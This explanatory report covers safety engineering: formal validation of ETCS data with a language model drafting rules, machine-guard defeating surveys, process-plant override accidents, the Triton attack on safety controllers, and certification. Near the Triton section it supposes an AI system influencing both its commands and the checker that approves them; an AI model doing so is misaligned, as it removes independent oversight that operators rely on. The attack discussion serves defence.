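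The European Train Control System (ETCS), which the Cambrian line uses, needs detailed data on distances and speed limits. In 2019, a French high-speed train under ETCS ran at 165 km/h through a set of points where the authorised speed was 100 km/h. France's accident investigators recommended that assessments of how railways validate ETCS data explicitly include formal-proof tools.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes an ongoing project at CLEARSY in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafts validation rules and the programs that read the data. One rule requires balises (transponders between the rails) in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. A solver checks every pair and reports any that are too close, which takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database.

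The language model can't approve its own output. The solver checks the data against the rules, a simulator tests any scenarios the model writes, and people review everything. These checks have already rejected one scenario that was correctly formatted but broke ETCS rules.

The solver doesn't check whether a rule matches the meaning of the ETCS specification. If the model wrote 0.5 metres instead of 5, the solver would accept balises that are far too close together, so human reviewers have to catch that error. Lecomte and Germain had not yet published results from their review. Of the 147 rules in the relevant parts of the specification, only 43 can be checked from the track data they use. They had formalised 22 of those, along with 60 engineering and consistency rules. The programs that convert the data for the solver are not certified.

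### What the proof leaves out

SafeCap's proofs assume that the signals and points are where the plan shows them, and that each wire leads to the equipment named in the program. The misplaced wires at Clapham and Balasore violated this kind of assumption. A separate safety case covers the interlocking's hardware.

Proofs about the source program don't cover the compiler either, which is why the CLEARSY controller uses two toolchains.

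The transition relation treats a cycle as a single step, so it doesn't show that the processor will finish on time or that a train can brake before a red signal. Timing also caused false alarms in the Siemens interlockings, where the solver reported violations when some outputs changed for a single cycle, too briefly for anyone to observe on the railway. Engineers can tell the tool to ignore these, but James and colleagues advise doing so only after studying the original counterexample.

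Some properties also depend on the interlocking that controls the next stretch of line. The Swansea tool lets engineers add a documented assumption about that interlocking, but the proof then applies only if the assumption is true.

Finally, the properties may be incomplete. Iliasov and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to prove in the strictest sense that trains will never collide, because drivers misjudge their braking and railways sometimes deliberately let two trains share a platform. SafeCap instead checks established signalling principles, which rest on expert review and about two centuries of operating experience. The designers of a new kind of robot would lack that operating experience and would have to think of most of the rules in advance.

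## Bypassing and overriding of safety functions

An interlock protects nobody while it is switched off, even if its rules are correct. Railways have written procedures for moving a train past a red signal, but factory workers often disable a guard without asking anyone. German accident insurers call this "defeating" a safeguard. Process plants, like railways, permit overrides, for example while a technician repairs a sensor, but then depend on someone remembering to remove them.

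### Two German surveys

According to DGUV, more than 400,000 accidents in Germany between 1998 and 2004 happened on stationary machines that were apparently in proper working order. These made up 60 per cent of all accidents on stationary machines and led the insurers to investigate how often workers had disabled the safeguards.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) combined two questionnaires. In one, about 1,000 safety experts, surveyed mostly at the insurers' training centres, estimated how common it was for workers to defeat protective devices. In the other, inspectors described some 200 machines on which they had found defeated devices. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that, on average, the experts thought workers in metalworking firms had permanently defeated 14 per cent of protective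 devices and temporarily defeated another 23 per cent, a total of 37 per cent. The inspectors' cases help to explain why people defeat safeguards, but they can't give a rate, because inspectors completed a form only when they had found a defeated safeguard or staff had pointed one out.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a second survey, in which 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, answered 16 questions in under five minutes. DGUV recruited them at trade fairs and seminars, through trade journals and on social media.

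| | 2006 study | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | 940 questionnaires, mostly from training centres | 839 volunteers |
| Sector | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What the percentage counts | Protective devices | Machines with defeated safeguards |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The drop from 37 to 27.2 per cent does not necessarily show progress, because the two figures count different things. If a workshop has ten machines with four guards each, and workers defeat one guard on each of four machines, they have defeated 10 per cent of the guards but affected 40 per cent of the machines. There is also some doubt about what the first figure counts, because DGUV's press release gave 37 per cent as a share of machines.

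Estimates also differed by sector. In the second survey, respondents from wood and metal working put the share of affected machines at 39.6 per cent, against 22.4 per cent in the chemical industry. The wood and metal working figure is close to the old 37 per cent, but these two figures cannot be compared either, because their units differ.

Both totals are also averages of people's estimates, not counts of machines. They may be too high if people who worry about defeating were more likely to answer the survey, or too low if workers hid defeated guards from safety staff. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees estimated 37.1 per cent and those from large companies 23.1 per cent, so a survey that reached more small firms would have produced a higher average.

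In DGUV's survey, 57.3 per cent of respondents thought defeating had become less common over the previous ten years, and 18.5 per cent thought it had become more common. This is weak evidence of a decline. But defeating is common enough to matter even if the estimates are far too high. If the true share were only a third of the estimated 27.2 per cent, about one machine in eleven would have a defeated safeguard at least some of the time.

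### When workers defeat safeguards

When asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat safeguards, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting, 52.1 per cent setup and adjustment, and 51.1 per cent repair. In all three, a worker may need to watch a moving part closely or move it in small steps, but an ordinary guard blocks the view or stops the machine. The pattern was similar in the earlier study, where respondents cited troubleshooting 423 times as a mode in which tampering was necessary, setting 372 times, and automatic operation only 143 times.

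People most often defeat movable guards, such as interlocked gates. In the second survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said people defeated them frequently or permanently. The share was 32.1 per cent for fixed guards and 14.9 per cent for devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls. DGUV says people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. These are shares of respondents, not of guards, so some of the difference may come from how many guards of each type the respondents had seen.

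A worker who defeats a guard for one task and then restores it mainly risks their own safety. A guard left defeated also endangers colleagues who don't know about it. Lüken and colleagues found that operators considerably underestimated the added danger, and that many could work faster by tampering and faced no consequences for it. Each shift without an incident then makes tampering seem more reasonable.

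In the second survey, 21.3 per cent of respondents had known a manufacturer's staff to defeat safeguards at their site, most often during installation, test runs and commissioning. Several reported that fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with a substitute actuator, which makes the guard switch register the guard as closed when it is open.

### What superiors know

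Of the respondents, 50.7 per cent said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9 per cent could definitely rule it out. DGUV compared the answers of these two groups.

| | Superiors tolerated defeating | Superiors did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents who reported an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

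DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on the safety of their staff. This is plausible, because a supervisor who ignores an open guard to meet a production target teaches the whole shift that the rule is optional. But the table shows only a correlation, which would also fit several other explanations.

The same person supplied all the answers in each case. A safety officer who inspects the workshop often will know of more defeated guards, more accidents and more superiors who knew about the defeated guards and did nothing. A consultant who supervises twenty companies also has more chances to come across each of these at least once. For accidents, cause and effect could run the other way, since an investigation after an injury may reveal that a superior knew.

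Company size could also explain part of the gap between 33 and 22.9 per cent. In small companies, which had more defeated safeguards, 59.1 per cent of respondents said that a superior had known, compared with 45 per cent in large ones. A rough calculation from DGUV's percentages suggests that company size explains only about one of the ten percentage points. It assumes that people who answered "no" came from the same mix of companies as everyone else who didn't answer "yes". Differences between industries might explain more.

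One of DGUV's statements about company size can't be right. DGUV says that the 18.6 per cent of respondents who considered defeating at least sometimes tolerable all came from small companies, but only 14 per cent of respondents worked in or for such companies.

Researchers could better test managers' influence by changing how managers respond to defeated guards in some companies but not others, and counting the defeated guards in both groups before and after the change.

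### Scoring the incentive to bypass

The guard-interlock standard, ISO 14119, calls for designers to consider why someone might want to defeat a guard. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) mentions an assessment matrix and an app for this purpose. The assessor lists the tasks people do on the machine and the operating modes available for each, then checks whether a worker can do each task in a permitted mode with the safeguard working. If so, the assessor asks what the worker would still gain by defeating it, such as speed, a better view, greater precision or less physical effort.

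Suppose a robot's gripper keeps dropping parts, and the technician has to watch it from close by while it moves. If the robot runs only with the gate closed, the technician can't do the job without defeating the gate switch, so the incentive to defeat it is very strong. The designer could add a setup mode in which the robot moves with the gate open, but only slowly and while the technician holds down an enabling switch. If the slow mode turns a five-minute job into an hour's work, the technician still has a reason to defeat the gate switch.

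*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of a longer checklist. Five safety practitioners at four companies used it to assess 37 activities on 18 machines. The checklist covers 72 possible incentives for bypassing, in five groups: ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine or its safeguards, and the company's attitude. The user marks each incentive as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect, and a spreadsheet then rates the probability of bypassing.

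| Rating | Do workers already bypass the safeguard? | Incentives present |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At least half have a significant effect |
| Significant | Yes | Fewer than half have a significant effect |
| Moderate | No | At least one |
| Low | No | None |

The rating depends mainly on whether workers already bypass the safeguard, so it has limited value as a prediction. One interlocked guard on a wire-drawing machine had 29 incentives to bypass it but rated only "moderate", because nobody was bypassing it yet. A fixed guard at a paper company had two incentives and rated "significant". The tool can help a company decide which existing problems to fix first, but it is less suited to judging a machine that nobody has used.

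The trial's detailed results cover 46 combinations of activity and safeguard. Workers were bypassing the safeguard in 20 of these, and in another 24 the practitioners saw incentives that might lead to bypassing later. Convenience was a factor in 18 of the 20 cases of bypassing. In 17, workers had to remove the safeguard to do the job because the machine had no suitable operating mode. Habit and a lack of management commitment were each factors in 11.

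All four companies judged the ratings accurate, although one said the tool wasn't appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing, and another didn't find it useful for identifying incentives. Three thought it would help prevent bypassing, and the fourth gave no answer. These opinions don't measure whether bypassing declined after the companies used the tool. The research team warned that safety practitioners who don't operate the machines may judge them subjectively, and recommended involving the operators.

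### Whether better design removes the motive

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, argues that manufacturers should first design machines so that workers have little reason to defeat the safeguards. Manufacturers should then make the safeguards harder to defeat, for example with coded switches, and use the controller to detect when workers have defeated them. A controller could raise an alarm if a gate that workers normally open every few minutes appeared to stay closed all day.

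The evidence supports taking the first step when a machine can't do a necessary job with its guards working. This was the case in 17 of the 20 bypasses in the trial, and it fits the prominence of troubleshooting and setup in both German surveys. Punishing workers in such cases would leave the job undone or make them hide the bypass better.

KANBrief reports that people also defeat safeguards on machines that have safe solutions, usually because the safeguards restrict their view or slow the work. In the 2006 study, according to DGUV, the great majority of the tampered machines were recent and had the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European law. At one company in the trial, workers were bypassing a light curtain, a type of safeguard that survey respondents thought people defeated least. Better design can remove the need to bypass safeguards, but some workers will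 still do it to save time, particularly if it has become a habit and their superiors accept it.

### Authorised overrides in process plants

Staff in a process plant sometimes disable a safety function for good reasons. A technician replacing a pressure transmitter may need to keep false readings from shutting down the plant, and operators may have to disable a low-flow trip while a pump starts. Engineers call this an override or inhibit, and the function does not protect the plant until somebody removes the override.

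If production continues, hours under override add to the PFD just as hours spent on testing do. For the shutdown valve with a yearly test and a PFD of 0.0088, 72 hours of overrides a year add 72 ÷ 8,760, or 0.0082. This raises the PFD to 0.017, which lowers the valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The valve stays in SIL 2 only if overrides total less than about 11 hours a year. If someone forgets to remove an override for two months, the average PFD for that year rises to about 0.17, which is too high for any SIL.

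This arithmetic assumes that emergencies are no more likely during an override than at other times. But people often use overrides during start-up and repairs, when the process is least stable. If emergencies are ten times as frequent in those hours, each hour of override adds roughly ten times as much risk.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, sets out good practice for overrides in *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), drawing on guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. A plant should have a formal policy, check that the method of bypassing is suitable, monitor the process while the interlock is off, set a time limit, and keep a record and share it with everyone affected. The time limit catches forgotten overrides, and the record lets the next shift see which protection is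 missing. Keyed switches or passwords can keep unauthorized people from using the bypass.

The Formosa Plastics plant that CSB was investigating, in Illiopolis, Illinois, had little of this. Maintenance staff could disable its gas detection with a toggle switch, and only the switch's position showed that the system was off. They also used wooden blocks to keep the deluge system from starting during maintenance, and nothing ensured that they removed the blocks afterwards. The deluge system over the reactors failed to start during the accident, but CSB couldn't determine why.

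### Formosa Plastics, 2004

The Illiopolis plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that it handled as a liquid under pressure. An interlock held each reactor's bottom valve closed while the reactor pressure exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had created an emergency procedure that conflicted with this interlock. If a reaction ran out of control and other measures failed, operators were to open the bottom valve and drain some of the contents into an empty reactor. The pressure would then be well above 10 psi, so the interlock would keep the valve closed. Borden therefore added a manual bypass. A supervisor had to authorise its use but didn't have to be present, and anyone could reach the bypass.

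On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning one reactor while the reactor in the same position in a neighbouring group was running at about 70 psi. CSB concluded that he probably went to the running one by mistake to drain the cleaning water. When the valve didn't open, he probably thought it was faulty and used the bypass. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. Five workers died, including the operator, so CSB reconstructed his actions from survivors' accounts and the positions of valves and hoses.

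The interlock had worked correctly, but the operator could not tell whether it was holding the valve shut or the valve was broken. The pressure gauges were on the upper level and he was on the lower one without a radio, so he would have had to climb the stairs to find out what was in the reactor. A pressure display beside the valve switch could have shown him why the valve stayed shut. Similarly, if a proof checker rejected an AI system's command without giving a reason, operators might not be able to tell whether the rejection was correct or the checker was faulty.

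Formosa and its predecessor, Borden, had several warnings. In 1992, a Borden hazard analysis recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that this one require a key, but nobody carried out either recommendation. A 1999 review recognised that emptying a running reactor could have severe consequences, but accepted the interlock, the written procedure and training as sufficient. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it removed the group leaders, who knew when a bypass was justified and could usually get permission for one. About two months before the explosion, another operator used the bypass without authorisation and transferred the contents of a running reactor by mistake. The plant set a deadline of 1 April to redesign the bypass, but its staff couldn't agree on a design.

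The CSB considered the interlock too easy to bypass to count as an independent layer of protection. Adding locks didn't fully solve the problem. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other. In May 2005, the control-room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, as the plant's policy required. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, unlocked the valve and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Requiring the control-room operator's consent had not provided an independent check that the cleaning operator was at the right reactor.

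### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Operators at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassed an interlock during a start-up, which some of them were used to doing. CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes how a vessel called the residue treater exploded on 28 August 2008. Two employees died, and eight firefighters and contractors were treated for possible exposure to toxic chemicals. The authorities advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

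The residue treater broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Operators first had to fill it to about 30 per cent with clean solvent and heat this to around 135 °C, so that methomyl would decompose as it arrived. In a cold vessel, the methomyl would accumulate and could later decompose all at once, releasing a great deal of heat. An interlock therefore kept the feed valve closed until the contents were hot enough, and another kept it closed until the liquid was circulating.

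The plant was restarting with a new control system and a new residue treater. The staff were short of solvent, some equipment didn't work, and the engineers hadn't finished checking the controls. The operators skipped the solvent fill and the heating, and bypassed the temperature interlock. The programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed too. The new control system required a password to bypass safety interlocks, and the control-room operators weren't supposed to have it.

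At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding methomyl residue into the nearly empty vessel. The night shift didn't mention this at the 6 a.m. handover. Operators expected little methomyl in the system so early in the start-up, but nobody had reviewed the laboratory results, which showed up to eight times the specified limit in samples from an earlier stage.

That evening the temperature began to rise, and at about 10.25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. Blockages in the vent pipe had often raised the pressure before, so the control-room operator sent two colleagues to check the vent. The vessel exploded at 10.33 p.m. while they were near it, and both died from their injuries.

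The bypass had probably seemed harmless in earlier start-ups because the other precautions were in place. Opening the feed valve a little early might cause no trouble with preheated solvent and the usual concentration of methomyl. This time the solvent was missing and the concentration was far too high, so the interlock was needed. Earlier uneventful bypasses gave the operators little evidence about the risk of a bypass when several other safeguards had failed.

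## Deliberate attacks on safety controllers

Functional safety calculations assume that parts fail by chance and people make honest mistakes. Even the operators who bypassed the interlock at Bayer CropScience did not want the vessel to explode. An intruder who wants an explosion can disable the safety function and then cause the emergency it was meant to handle.

### Why the failure arithmetic leaves out attackers

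The formula PFD ≈ λτ/2 assumes that hidden failures occur randomly at a steady rate and that emergencies occur independently of them. Neither assumption holds for attacks. Their frequency depends on the attackers' motives and skill, and a method that works on one controller may work on every other controller with the same software. An attacker can also wait until the safety function is disabled before causing the emergency.

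Redundancy gives little protection either. Three processors can outvote one that has failed, but an intruder who can change the program can change it on all three. This corresponds to β = 1 in the earlier model of shared failures. The processors still agree, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the change. A proof test may also miss it if the altered program works normally until it receives a particular command.

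The third edition of IEC 61508 sets binding requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis. IEC otherwise refers engineers to the IEC 62443 series for security and to a technical report, IEC TR 63069, for coordinating security with safety. Coordination matters because the two can conflict. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords, which is normal in an office, could keep a control room operator from acting in an emergency.

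IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Engineers who follow it divide a plant into zones with similar security needs and restrict the connections between them, called conduits. The series has four security levels, SL 1 to SL 4, which are easy to confuse with SILs. A security level describes the threat a system should withstand, from casual misuse at SL 1 to a skilled, well-funded and determined group at SL 4. A SIL 3 certificate therefore does not show how well a controller would resist an intruder, and a security level can't be used in the PFD formula.

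Engineers recognised the danger before the first known attack. HSE lists a 2013 technical report on security countermeasures for safety instrumented systems, and published its own guidance for inspectors in March 2017.

### The Triton intrusion, 2017

In 2017, intruders installed malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators call the software Triton, Trisis or HatMan. *One Year After Triton* (2018), published by the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, calls the incident the world's first known cyberattack on a safety instrumented system. The British and American governments have not named the plant in their statements, but E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* identifies it as Petro Rabigh.

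The controllers were Triconex safety PLCs, which have three redundant channels. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the plant used them to monitor burner management and sulphur recovery systems. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents* says the malware could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

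A mistake by the attackers revealed the intrusion. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several of the controllers detected, and the plant went to its safe state. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider Electric's Andrew Kling dates the shutdown to 4 August 2017. Investigators then found the malware while examining the shutdown. In its reasons for sanctions, reproduced in the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions* (2022), the British government adds that the plant was down for more than a week and cites evidence that the attackers triggered the shutdown accidentally while trying to cause a highly dangerous physical event.

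*Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, a Control Engineering article by experts from Schneider Electric and a consultancy, says the controller shut the plant down as designed. That is true, but its self-checks reacted to a programming error in the malware. Without that error, the controller might not have tripped.

The FBI says the attackers used the malware in June and again in August, which gave them a chance to learn from their mistakes in between. The UK government counts two emergency shutdowns. If the first was in June, it did not stop the intrusion. Staff can easily miss an attack if they look only for a faulty part after an unexplained shutdown. After the August shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

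The American and British authorities blame a Russian state research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, known as TsNIIKhM.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The US Treasury sanctions the institute |
| June 2021 | A US grand jury indicts Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute |
| 24 March 2022 | The US unseals the indictment, and Britain sanctions the institute |
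| 31 March 2022 | The US Treasury sanctions Gladkikh, the institute's director and a deputy director |

The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment, which alleges that the group designed the malware to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. The indictment also alleges that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted. Russia routinely denies such accusations, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020) notes.

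### How an intruder removes independence

The intruders targeted the plant's distributed control system, which runs the process in normal operation, as well as its safety controllers, according to US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* (2022). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns in an alert that a compromised safety system is most damaging when somebody attacks the process at the same time.

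The reactor example from the start shows why. Its figure of one rupture in 50,000 years, or 0.00002 a year, is the frequency of control-system failures multiplied by the shutdown's PFD. The multiplication is valid only if the shutdown is no more likely to fail when the control system does. An intruder who controls both can raise the temperature and block the shutdown, so the probability that the shutdown fails is close to 1. Attacks then cause ruptures as often as they succeed. If that were once in 1,000 years (an invented figure), ruptures would be 50 times as frequent as the company had decided to tolerate. Perfect hardware would barely help, because it would remove only the 0.00002 ruptures a year from random failures and leave the 0.001 from attacks.

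The operator's alarm might not help either, because the intruder can make the alarm and the temperature display look normal if both depend on the control system. The calculation can then no longer count on the alarm and the operator, or on the other two layers. The same problem would arise if an AI system could influence both its commands and the checker that approves them.

Nobody has enough data to estimate reliably how often such attacks occur. Designers therefore can't show that the risk is below one in 50,000 years, but they can make sure that no single intrusion gives control of every layer.

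### Defences that don't rely on the controller's own software

Most of the official advice after Triton aimed to keep intruders away from the safety controller. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, relays the manufacturer's recommendations that plants put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and never connect the computers used to program them to any other network. The FBI considers most of this advice also applicable to other makes of controller, because attackers could design similar malware for them.

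Isolation is inconvenient because managers and maintenance staff want data from the safety system. The FBI recommends sending it through a unidirectional gateway, which typically has a transmitter on the safety side and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave but no command can come back. Isolation is also incomplete, because engineers still have to carry program changes in on a laptop or memory stick, which the FBI says they should scan first. Many plants have given up isolation to save money and run safety and production on shared processors and networks, although the checks on safety messages don't stop an attacker from forging them.

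A physical key switch on the controller can block program changes while it is in the "run" position, and a remote intruder can't turn it. Triton could install itself only while the switch was in the "program" position, and SecurityWeek reports Schneider Electric's claim that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed the recommended practice. The manufacturer has an interest in that conclusion, since its own product also had a vulnerability, but ICS-CERT also lists the key position as a condition for the malware to work. The switch gives no protection while it is left in the "program" position, so plants can set an alarm for that position, and the FBI recommends regular audits of the keys. The switch should also block changes electrically, because if software only reads its position, an intruder who has altered that software could bypass the switch.

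Signed software lets the controller check where a program came from. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature for each release, and the controller verifies it with a matching public key before accepting the release. Inspectors compare a different kind of program signature after an acceptance test. It reveals changes, but anyone with the programming tool can produce a valid one for a new program. An intruder who takes over an authorised engineer's computer may still be able to get a harmful program digitally signed, and a check at loading time does not detect later changes to the memory.

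Hardwired protection can still work after all of these have failed. In the overpressure example, designers could wire a mechanical pressure switch in series with the solenoid valve. The switch would open at 85 bar and cut the current, whatever either controller commands. Ignoring the switch's short delay, the solenoid and the shutdown valve would then take 5.7 seconds to respond, while the pressure rose by 11.4 bar to 96.4 bar. A setting of 90 bar would be too high, because the pressure would reach 101.4 bar and the vessel can withstand only 100.

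The pressure switch still depends on the shutdown valve, which might be stuck. A spring-loaded relief valve large enough for the full inflow would protect the vessel without that valve or electricity. Both devices respond only to pressure, so neither would stop an intruder from mixing the wrong chemicals or starting a robot while someone is in its cell. A designer has to find the worst things the controllers could do together and provide a separate physical limit for each, which isn't always possible.

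### Security updates and certified software

A safety controller may run the same software for a decade, whereas office computers receive security updates every month or so. The manufacturer has to reassess a new version before selling it for safety functions. The plant then has to load it, usually during a shutdown, and retest the safety functions.

Frequent updates could make the plant less safe. If each one takes a safety function out of service for eight hours while production continues, twelve updates a year add 96 ÷ 8,760, or 0.011, to the PFD, which alone exceeds the SIL 2 limit. Each update can also introduce a new fault, as a software change did in the Hong Kong signalling system.

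Delaying updates leaves safety controllers vulnerable to known attacks. In June 2018, ten months after the August 2017 attack, Schneider Electric released a version that fixed the vulnerability Triton had exploited. In March 2022, the FBI reported that older, vulnerable versions were still in use. *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module*, a 2020 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers flaws in Triconex versions for which fixes had become available between 2009 and 2015.

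A plant can reasonably wait longer to fix a flaw if attackers face another obstacle than if anyone on the network can exploit it. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009 MP and TCM 4351B* (2021) describes two flaws that could make a module reset, but only with the key switch in the "program" position. The company rated their severity at 3.9 out of 10. A plant that keeps the key in "run" could sensibly leave such a repair, which involves reloading the module's software, until its next scheduled maintenance.

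Designers can ease the conflict by keeping the certified program small and putting the parts that need frequent changes outside it. Technicians can then update a firewall every month without touching the shutdown logic. This works only if the safety function can act without the firewall. Otherwise, a bad update could block the shutdown.

### Advisories of 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers and authorities continue to report flaws in safety controllers. In January 2025, Schneider Electric published a notification covering the safety version of its Modicon M580 controller. A CISA advisory of 16 July 2026, listed by the German security service CERT@VDE, describes flaws in Rockwell Automation's GuardLogix safety controllers that could let an attacker stop a device from working (a denial-of-service attack).

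On 1 September 2026, CISA (2026) released eight more advisories on industrial control systems, one of which names GuardLogix in its title. Another covers a denial-of-service flaw that Rockwell Automation itself reported. According to 1898 & Co.'s *Denial-of-Service Vulnerability in Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers*, the flaw affects two GuardLogix product lines as well as ordinary controllers, and is rated 7.5 or 8.7 out of 10 for severity, depending on the version of the scale.

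If a controller's outputs switch off when it stops, a denial-of-service attack should cause a spurious trip, which interrupts production but leaves a press or a gas line safe. But when the safe state needs power, as with a fire pump, the same attack could disable the protection.

A published flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. Triton is the only confirmed attack on a safety controller that the American and British governments described in their 2022 statements. In January 2018, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, the manufacturer knew of no other victims, but four years later the FBI warned that the group behind Triton was still targeting energy companies. The public record is likely to be incomplete. Triton was discovered because a bug in it tripped the plant, and security companies did not publish their findings until December 2017, four months later. Malware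 without that bug could have stayed on the controllers unnoticed.

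## Certification and what a certificate attests

A plant that buys a safety controller usually can't read its source code or repeat its failure calculations, so it relies on a certificate from a company that has examined both. The certificate covers the product under stated conditions, but not the wiring errors, bypasses and forgotten overrides involved in the earlier accidents.

### Who certifies and who pays

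Several separate companies share the name TÜV, from the German for "technical inspection association". According to exida, an American competitor, three of them assess functional safety: TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Nord. All three are private. TÜV companies issued the earliest functional safety certificates under a German standard, before IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. exida, whose staff include former TÜV engineers, had certified more than 600 products by June 2017.

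Accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, check certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* for exida includes exida's functional safety scheme, and its *Certificate of Accreditation* for UL, which ran until December 2025, included UL's schemes for functional safety and autonomy.

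IEC 61508 requires evidence that assessors are competent, but doesn't require them to be accredited. exida says that most buyers insist on accreditation anyway. It adds that some accredited certifiers don't follow their accredited process and then may not print the accreditation body's logo on the certificate, so a missing logo is worth asking about.

The manufacturer normally chooses the certifier, commissions the work and pays for it.

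### How TÜV SÜD assessed a Siemens safety PLC

*Report to the Certificate Z10 16 06 20080 004* (Effenberger, 2019) describes TÜV SÜD's assessment of the SIMATIC S7 F/FH, a family of Siemens safety PLCs for chemical plants, offshore processes and machinery. Siemens commissioned the assessment in 2015. The controllers already had a certificate for the first edition of IEC 61508, and the new certificate covered the second edition at SIL 3.

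Unlike the two-processor design described earlier, these controllers run the safety program in two different forms on a single processor and compare the results. The output modules also make their own checks. A customer can add a second processor, but only to keep the plant running if one fails. The assessors therefore have to ask whether one fault in the shared processor could corrupt both results in the same way.

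An assessment of this kind usually starts with the manufacturer's safety plan, which sets out who does each task, by what method, and who reviews it. In the failure analysis that follows, engineers list the ways each part of the circuit can fail and work out what the controller would do in each case. For example, an output transistor might fail ten times per billion hours (an invented figure), half the time by no longer conducting and half the time by conducting permanently.

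| Failure | Effect | Per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stops conducting | Output switches off, a safe failure | 5 |
| Conducts permanently, and the test pulse reveals it | Controller switches off the other transistor | 4.95 |
| Conducts permanently, and nothing reveals it | Dangerous undetected failure | 0.05 |

Adding up such rows for every part gives the controller's failure rates. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the test pulses detect 99 per cent of the permanently conducting transistors. If they detected only 90 per cent, the last figure would be ten times as high.

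Fault-injection tests check such assumptions. A tester might short-circuit a transistor or change a value in memory, then measure whether the controller reaches its safe state in time. To be 95 per cent confident that the self-tests detect at least 99 per cent of faults, a tester would have to inject about 300 randomly chosen faults and find that the self-tests detect all of them. ANAB (2026) lists fault-injection tests to IEC 61508-2 among the work it has accredited exida to do.

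TÜV SÜD also analysed and tested the Siemens software, and checked electrical safety and resistance to heat, mechanical stress and electromagnetic interference. It reviewed the manuals and the quality management in manufacturing. Quality management matters because a factory can change a supplier or a production step after the laboratory has tested its samples. One TÜV SÜD company did the testing, and another issued the certificate.

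TÜV SÜD produced eight versions of the report between December 2015 and October 2019. Some only corrected wording, while others covered new editions of standards or, at Siemens' request in 2019, added standards for burners. For its own clients, exida requires periodic reassessments that cover engineering changes, field failures and changes to the development process. It prints the date of the next reassessment where buyers can see it.

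### Reading the certificate

A buyer who reads a current TÜV SÜD certificate for the PNOZmulti 2, a safety controller made by Pilz, still has much to look up.

| Item | What TÜV SÜD attests | What the buyer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The components listed in a separate report | Whether the list includes the delivered modules and versions |
| General standard | IEC 61508, parts 1 to 3, 2010 edition, up to SIL 3 | Which level the complete safety function reaches |
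| Machinery standards | ISO 13849-1:2023 up to PL e, and IEC 62061:2021 | Whether a later edition applies |
| Process standard | IEC 61511-1:2017 | Whether the plant meets its own duties under that standard |
| Conditions | Compliance only if the user meets the specifications in the current report | Whether the installation meets them |
| Expiry | April 2031, unless TÜV SÜD cancels it earlier | Whether the certificate is still valid |

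The certificate will probably still be valid when the third edition of IEC 61508 replaces the 2010 edition, which could happen in early 2027. Buyers couldn't then assume that the controller meets the new requirements on programming tools, although it would be no less safe than before.

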